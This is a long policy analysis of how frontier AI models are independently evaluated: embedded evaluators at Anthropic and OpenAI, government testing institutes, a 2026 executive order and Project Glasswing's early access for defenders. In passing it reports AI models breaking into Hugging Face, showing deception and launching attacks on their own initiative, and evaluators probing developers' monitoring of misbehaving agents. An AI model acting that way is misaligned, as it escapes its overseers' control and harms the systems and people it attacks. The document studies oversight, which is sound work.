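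1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. **Several evaluators.** A company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
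3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have reasonable protection from lawsuits and can expect their funding to continue after an unflattering report.
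5. **Access.** Evaluators can use the systems, data and offices that senior employees use for similar risk assessments, and can talk to staff in private. There are exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

These conditions cover money, other business, text and retaliation. The letter's introduction lists what evaluators should examine, and the fourth condition protects their choice of methods, but none of the five clearly gives evaluators the right to decide what to investigate next.

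Some signatories, including people from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, also have an interest in the outcome. Their organizations do this kind of work and would benefit from a rule that excludes consultancies with other business at the same developer. That doesn't make the rule wrong, and the conditions would bind these organizations too.

The Forum gives AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, as an example of how to write down such conditions. It lists a mental health evaluation by Transluce, SecureBio's principles and a METR report as early adoptions. For the METR report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against them. According to METR's posts, collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models, saw their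 chains of thought and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

AEF-1 helps only when a developer agrees to its terms, and the Forum itself wants conditions of this kind to become enforceable.

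### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting evaluators work on its premises, and its two main arrangements differ considerably. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the first had begun. A month earlier, it had signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that six METR evaluators had moved in, with access comparable to an employee's and the right to publish their conclusions without a veto.

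Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it still has considerable power over what METR publishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that the company can require redactions within categories of sensitive information agreed in advance, and decides whether a given fact belongs in one of them. METR therefore has more secure control over the judgements it publishes than over the evidence it can include.

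The second arrangement is with the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on the same day as the Forum's letter, says the evaluators will attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, so Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

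Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic also said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, neither of which yet pays for this work. She adds that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In December, 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

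| The Forum's condition | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Takes free tokens but no cash; some staff have close social ties to AI companies | Anthropic funds the work and has a large commercial partnership with Accenture |
| Several evaluators | Expertise in AI agents and automated AI research | Expertise in how businesses use AI |
| Transparency | Publishes without a veto; Anthropic rules on redactions | Reporting terms still unsettled in September |
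| Protection from retaliation | Has other funders, but relies on Anthropic for access | Could lose both the evaluation work and other business |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Planned to be comparable to an employee's; details unsettled in September |

Accenture fails the Forum's first condition, which rules out other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. It might pass Anthropic's test, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it would survive without Anthropic. But a firm that meets this test can still want to protect a partnership. Faculty staff who write an unwelcome report may have colleagues elsewhere in Accenture whose work depends on Claude.

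Accenture could still be worth using, because METR is small, and a consultancy can supply many more people and knows how businesses use these models. Accenture would be most useful as a red team, since Anthropic can check for itself each fault that Accenture reports. If Accenture reported no faults, that should carry less weight than the same report from METR, at least until Accenture has published findings that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

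Anthropic does better on the second condition. It also works with SecureBio and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. If several evaluators examined the same question, readers could at least see whether they agreed.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It had begun the work on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedding arrangement, and finished on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing, but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly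 to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

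The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain.

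Access to private documents let METR find something it could not have learned by prompting a model. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

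In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety rules. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but evidently let METR publish the disagreement.

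Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the main assessment. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the METR staff on the project judged that progress had about doubled in speed. Readers can check that judgment against the benchmark analysis, but against little of the other evidence.

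Anthropic had a plausible safety reason to keep the evidence from other developers. If the evidence showed how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was studying. But the same information would help Anthropic's competitors commercially, so safety and profit concerns would lead to the same redactions, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

Anthropic's right to redact anything non-public was wider than the predefined categories in the October arrangement, perhaps because the work began earlier. If so, later reports should contain more evidence. But a category such as intellectual property could cover almost everything METR learned about how Anthropic trains its models.

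### What other developers have done

OpenAI's first embedded assessment took place after its models broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating how the models had behaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

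OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since promised evaluators access similar to that of employees. METR and Redwood returned for the three-week attack on OpenAI's monitoring, and in November OpenAI began the pilot with four organisations. OpenAI now has more evaluators on site than it had in the summer, but it could end a pilot more easily than a standing arrangement.

Google DeepMind has been more cautious. Its safety framework provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision with the company. Google, like Meta, took part in METR's pilot risk assessment in the spring and gave METR access to internal models and non-public evidence. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, was among the executives whose calls for embedding prompted the Forum's letter. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support. However, the two embedded assessments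 that Charnock and colleagues describe took place at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Does working inside a company cost evaluators their independence?

Evaluators work inside a company because much of what could go wrong happens there. Charnock and colleagues argue that an outsider with only a finished checkpoint can't tell whether a developer's monitors would catch a misbehaving agent, or whether anyone reads the alerts. On site, an evaluator can test the monitors, question the staff who use them and quickly follow up on surprising answers. The developer can also show evaluators sensitive systems under physical supervision instead of sending material elsewhere. Nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants have on-site inspectors, and Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners.

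Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects this comparison. Writing in September, after Anthropic's chief executive had named METR as a possible embedded evaluator, Gyges argues that METR is too close to the company, too small and too weak. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw.

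Gyges also points out that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its funds from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has largely stopped taking Coefficient's money but received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits this is impossible to prove.

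These links are a good reason to read METR's reports carefully, but they don't show that METR has softened any of them. METR rejected Anthropic's argument in May and disputed the company's reading of the threshold in November, and METR's staff found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring. An evaluator that wanted above all to please Anthropic would probably have done none of this. But the record is imperfect evidence, because the public can't see criticisms METR decided not to make.

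Gyges's complaint about size is stronger. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but they can't observe everything the company does. Adding Accenture would help with this but worsen the conflict of interest. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, wants reviewers to have skills suited to the system they assess. Few groups know enough about frontier models to use deep access well, which limits the choice further.

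METR differs most clearly from a bank examiner in its authority. The law gives an examiner the right to enter a bank, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner for writing a report it dislikes. Gyges points out that METR has no such right and that Anthropic could remove it at will. Publicity gives METR some protection, since removing an evaluator soon after a critical report would look bad. That protection would be weakest when a report threatened to harm the company far more than the embarrassment would.

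Cotra would address worries about friendly evaluators differently, by having evaluators publish their evidence. If they explain what they saw and how they analysed it, other scientists can judge the quality of the investigation, and a company gains less by choosing a lenient evaluator. She believes METR came close to this in its report on the Hugging Face break-in. METR did not share its prompts or code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

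The November assessment shows how hard it is to combine deep access with publishing enough for readers to judge the findings themselves. At OpenAI, METR saw relatively little in six days and could publish enough for readers to form their own view. At Anthropic, it saw much more over eleven weeks, but readers had to rely on its judgement for most of what mattered. Two cases don't establish a rule, and the subjects differed, since a past break-in reveals fewer trade secrets than current research methods. But the more an evaluator sees, the more there is for the developer to redact, so deep access can make it harder for readers to detect a biased evaluator.

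A third party could help restore that check by judging the redactions. METR did this for Anthropic in March 2026, when it read the full text of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed its five redactions (METR, 2026). Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. When the redacted report is METR's own, somebody else would have to check it. A second evaluator with the same access could read the removed passages and state whether they supported the conclusion.

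Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, a narrow right to redact, and a statement of whether any redaction is material. They say the developer should give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. They also suggest cooling-off periods that limit how soon evaluators could take jobs where their inside knowledge would be useful. These would also protect independence if they covered jobs at the company under assessment. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper co-wrote the paper and signed the Forum's letter, so the two documents' support for similar conditions is not wholly independent.

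Such terms would still depend on the developer's consent. If a company fails to resolve a serious concern, the paper recommends taking it first to the company's board or another oversight body and, as embedding matures, to government. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A state body could fund the work without the developer's money and read the redacted evidence without publishing it.

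## Government institutes: testing before release

A government can pay for its own tests and give its testers secrets that no private evaluator is allowed to see. But the public may learn even less about the results than it does from a private evaluator, and the testers answer to politicians who have their own interests.

### What a state can test

When Lauren Kahn tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, she could compare its answers with what a search engine would have given her. Suppose a newer model describes a weapon-making step that appears in no public source. A private tester can't tell whether the model made it up or worked out something true that governments keep secret, but a tester with a security clearance can check it against classified records. The check has to happen at a secure site, because a transcript with the correct answers marked would itself be dangerous.

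Cleared staff also help test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. A government knows the layout of its own networks and some of their weak points, and is unlikely to share that knowledge with a company or charity. If a model finds a way in, officials can fix the system before the model is released.

Officials who run their own tests can also check whether developers are exaggerating. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who thinks AI companies have good reasons to raise alarms about their models but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities".

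The main drawback of government testing is secrecy. METR could still publish its main conclusions when Anthropic redacted the evidence behind them, but a government tester may be unable to publish even its conclusions if they are classified.

A state also has its own stake in the results. The National Security Agency (NSA), which has a leading role in the newest American scheme, defends government networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it might sometimes prefer to keep quiet about a weakness a model finds. The government is also a customer. According to Axios, a White House directive in June 2026 gave security agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

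### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

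The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do related research. CAISI focuses on capabilities and risks that affect national security, so its work doesn't cover many of the faults that matter to a partner's customers. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models.

Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI needs these versions for the same reason private evaluators do. A government also wants them because a foreign state that stole the weights would have the model without the developer's filters and could train away the refusals.

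Evaluators from other parts of government can join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST expects developers to use the shared information to improve their products voluntarily.

The public learns much less. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but not the names of the unreleased models or CAISI's findings. CAISI has published other work, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so CAISI probably had no confidentiality agreement to respect.

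The announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no power to delay a release.

CAISI's position within the government also looks insecure. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job of director after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down its May announcement soon after posting it, while the White House was working on an executive order about AI. An administration can pressure its own institute by replacing the director or giving the work to another agency.

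### AISI's arrangements

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks or help with biological threats (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). Developers give it access voluntarily. Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

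Like CAISI, AISI has tested models with some protections off, but it also publishes some of its findings. In summer 2026, it published a report warning that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and carried out attacks on their own initiative. Such a report is more useful to outsiders than a count of completed evaluations.

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes AISI's role as more institutionalised than the American government's. That fairly describes AISI's working relationships, but it still depends on developers choosing to cooperate. Koopman writes that the pace of AI progress has put AISI under growing pressure and that several staff have reportedly taken leave because of stress.

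### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave the security agencies the leading role in a new testing scheme (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting other officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director.

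The agencies then had to design a voluntary framework for developers, which works as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Axios described the window as 30 days before public release, but the order counts it back from release to other trusted partners. If those partners then use the model in a two-month preview, the government will have had it for up to three months by the time the public gets it.

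The order's maximum of 30 days is about 21 business days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example of an adequate minimum. An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, along with limits on use and disclosure. It also requires protection against insider risk, the danger that someone authorized to use the model will copy it or leak what they learn. That danger would be greatest with a version whose safeguards were off. The order leaves the specific protections to be worked out later, and the law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine them carefully before taking part.

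The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can decline to take part, and the order does not let the NSA forbid a release.

The scheme covers less than CAISI's agreements. The cyber benchmark would miss a model that was poor at hacking but very good at virology. The order doesn't name CAISI, although it requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST. BGR notes that the May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer at HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask whether the administration was reducing CAISI's role or redefining it.

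| | CAISI agreements | June order's framework | AISI arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements with at least five developers | Voluntary participation | Voluntary cooperation |
| Subject | National security capabilities and risks | Cyber capabilities | Dangerous capabilities and misuse, including cyberattacks and biological threats |
| Time before release | About a week each for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access | Eight days and three working days for the same two models |
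| Who learns the results | CAISI, other agencies and developers | Government agencies, and developers "as appropriate" | AISI, developers and, for some findings, the public |

Keeping the benchmark secret has a plausible purpose. If the NSA published it, attackers would learn which skills worry the agency most, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also makes the decision hard to challenge. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that the order sets no deadline for the government's reply. Because developers see the assessments only "as appropriate", they may not learn why a model qualified. Ropes & Gray adds that the public can't comment on the criteria, as it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

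Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, did too, but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to discuss it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese news service Yicai, reported that the government would share the details only with the companies at the meeting. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been quite finished.

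Little more emerged over the following weeks. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details remained confidential. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

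Some secrecy about the benchmark is easy to defend, but there is less reason to keep the procedure secret. An attacker would gain little from knowing how long a review takes, who may see the weights, or how a developer can appeal. A start-up that did not attend the August meeting needs to know these things before deciding whether to take part.

Two people at the meeting said government advisers had told the companies that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models for now. This exemption is odd if the aim is to find dangerous capabilities before release, because the case for testing first is stronger for an open-weight model than for an equally capable closed one. A developer can add filters to a closed model after launch or withdraw it, but can't recall weights that people have already copied. Those people can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

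One argument for the exemption is that open models increase competition and help defenders, as Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia contend in opposing early restrictions on models. Another is that an American scheme would miss open models from other countries, so it might burden American developers without keeping such models away from attackers. But a 30-day test would still leave a developer free to publish its weights afterwards. The exemption makes sense only if American open-weight models are well below the threshold, and the public doesn't know where the threshold is.

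### How voluntary is it?

The order denies any licensing power, but the government has other ways to restrict a model. According to 高, in mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Stan mentions a ban on releasing Anthropic's latest models to any foreign national, which was probably the same measure. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to customers that officials approved.

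Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement soft compliance. In her view, companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it used and why it had restricted Anthropic's exports. They wanted Congress to set clear rules to replace the White House's changing instructions.

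Export controls give developers a reason to avoid testing. WSGR Data Advisor considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for such controls, and the order's denial of licensing power does not mention export controls. A developer that submits its model could therefore provide evidence for restricting its own sales. But Levi and colleagues warn that companies that don't take part may be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

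### Which country tests first

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September. Its sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg. According to Stan, it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

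The American official explained that the developers were American companies and that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. On 1 September it announced that it was limiting the model to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two times within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, but Stan and Koopman name only Mythos 5.1. Both companies refused to comment on the request, and the White House did not answer questions from Politico or Bloomberg.

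AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged earlier in September that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. He said it still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. If the American policy covered every new model, Astra's testing suggests that AISI could sometimes test second and still finish before release.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times carried Reuters' account of that report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies had not immediately responded to the report. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the British government was meanwhile preparing to call for tougher AI security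 and international regulation.

The American request had a reasonable basis. Every additional organisation that holds a model adds some risk of a leak, and a government may want to repair its systems before more organisations receive a model that can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and banks. But giving AISI access adds little risk compared with a preview among dozens of companies, and British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones. If AISI receives the model only after release, British defenders will have less time to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them.

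The delay depends on whether the governments test in turn or together. If the US takes its full 30 days and AISI then needs the eight days it had with Opus 4.5, the developer must either wait 38 days or release the model before AISI has finished. If both tested at the same time, the wait would be 30 days. If three governments took 30 days each in turn, the developer would wait 90 days, the same length as the window in the rejected May draft.

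Giving the US priority would also deprive it of a timely second opinion. Two institutes that test the same checkpoint separately can compare results before release, while the developer can still act on a disagreement. AISI also publishes some of its work, whereas findings from a classified NSA benchmark may never become public.

Ropes & Gray expects that developers outside the US may face objections at home if they submit models to an American intelligence agency. Their governments could justify holding those models back with the same reasoning the White House applied to Britain.

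AISI couldn't have overruled the request, because it has no right to access the models. Its good relations with developers were of limited use once the developers' own government asked them to wait. A British law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain would give AISI more leverage, though a developer could respond by releasing the model there late or not at all.

### Proposals for compulsory testing

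So far, the Trump administration has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September, the president and the leaders of several AI companies signed the accord under which Anthropic pledged to work with outside evaluators. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main commitments as stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether these steps will later become law.

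In October, the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These deadlines make the accord more concrete, but it remains non-binding. Private auditors would also raise the same problems of payment and other business as Accenture. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

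Developers disagree about what a law should require. 高's account from August gives their positions:

- **Anthropic** wants compulsory testing and independent evaluation, and supports a government power to block the deployment of high-risk models. It opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong.
- **OpenAI** wants a single federal standard for national security to replace state rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, would first encourage states to pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt for the whole country.
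- **Google** proposes an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to check voluntary safety audits. It would handle harms such as those to children by updating existing laws.

In the House of Representatives, a bill called the FRONTIER Act has support from both parties.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

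Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. That concern is partly justified here. Small companies may not be able to afford a team to deal with government testers, as large ones can, and Anthropic would help shape rules that its rivals must follow. A high threshold for required testing would reduce the problem, because only companies that can pay for very expensive training would have to submit their models.

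The present arrangement is also open to regulatory capture. A few large companies discussed the framework in private, and their smaller competitors can't read it. A published law would at least let those competitors see whether a rule favoured the companies that had asked for it. Google's proposal may be more vulnerable to capture than Anthropic's, because the industry would support the body that checked its audits.

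### Whether a tester should be able to block a release

A government without the power to block a release can ask for more time, but the developer can refuse and release the model even if the government has found a serious danger. The developer will have customers waiting and competitors close behind. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for tests that it called necessary in its own system card.

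Giving a government institute the power to block releases could make its tests worse. CAISI receives models with reduced safeguards because developers choose to provide them. If a bad result could stop a launch, developers would have a reason to provide as little as the law allowed and to dispute each finding. A law could require them to hand over the weights, but it would be much harder to make engineers mention worrying experiments that nobody had asked about.

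The tester's incentives would change as well, because an institute that had allowed a release might be slow to admit that it had missed something. Customers might treat its permission as proof that the model was safe, which a week of testing can't provide. Officials could use the power for political reasons, or customers and competitors might suspect that they had. The senators' questions about Anthropic's export restrictions show how hard that suspicion is to dispel when the government doesn't explain its standards.

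Separating testing from the decision to restrict a model would remove some of these problems. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. An AI institute could report its findings to a different office, which would decide whether to delay a release. Developers would still worry about the consequences of a bad result, but the institute would not have to defend its own earlier decisions. The US already has a rough version of this division, with the NSA assessing models and the Commerce Department controlling exports, but it has no published standard for when a finding should lead to a restriction.

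A limited power to delay releases seems better than a general licence or no power. The law could set the threshold in general terms, keep the test questions secret, and require a decision within a fixed period. The deciding office would have to give its reasons to the developer and to a court that can handle classified evidence. If the office missed the deadline, the release could go ahead. This would still cause some unnecessary delays, and a court might defer too readily to the security agencies. But developers would know the procedure in advance, which they could not in June.

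Blocking a release would not prevent harm that a model causes before release, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei's proposal addresses this by letting the government block risky training, but that would be much more intrusive, since officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. To reduce this danger without approving each training run, a government could set security conditions for development and send inspectors to check that developers meet them.

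## Trusted partners: early use by chosen companies

Trusted partners use a dangerous model before release, usually to find flaws in their own software, whereas government institutes receive it to learn what it can do.

A developer with such a model has two simpler choices. It could release the model to everyone at once, but attackers would then start looking for flaws on the same day as defenders. It could keep the model to itself, but the flaws would still be there when another company built something similar. Letting defenders go first is better than either if three premises hold:

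1. The model finds serious flaws that defenders would otherwise have missed.
2. Defenders can fix those flaws before attackers get a comparable model.
3. The model does not leak in the meantime.

Anthropic relied on this argument when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, and the project has now produced enough evidence to test each premise.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview, and on what terms

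Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to tell each other what they learned, as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

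On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, named Samsung and NATO among the new organisations.

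CISA, the American agency that defends civilian government networks, waited longer than the launch partners for access. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency got full access around 10 June, and that the White House had not yet set clear rules for how it should use the model.

### Finding the flaws

Mythos Preview has found flaws that people and older tools had missed. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, though Mozilla may have searched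 harder the second time.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, over 33,000 of them serious. These figures come from a survey that only some partners answered.

The flaws that Anthropic itself found in open-source software are easier to check. By May, outside security firms had reviewed most of a batch of 1,752 that the model rated high or critical, and Anthropic had reviewed the rest. The reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the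 maintainers 51.3%. The number of serious flaws may therefore be little more than half of what Claude's ratings suggest.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. If public models could find the same flaws, attackers already had that ability, and holding Mythos back didn't give defenders much of a head start.

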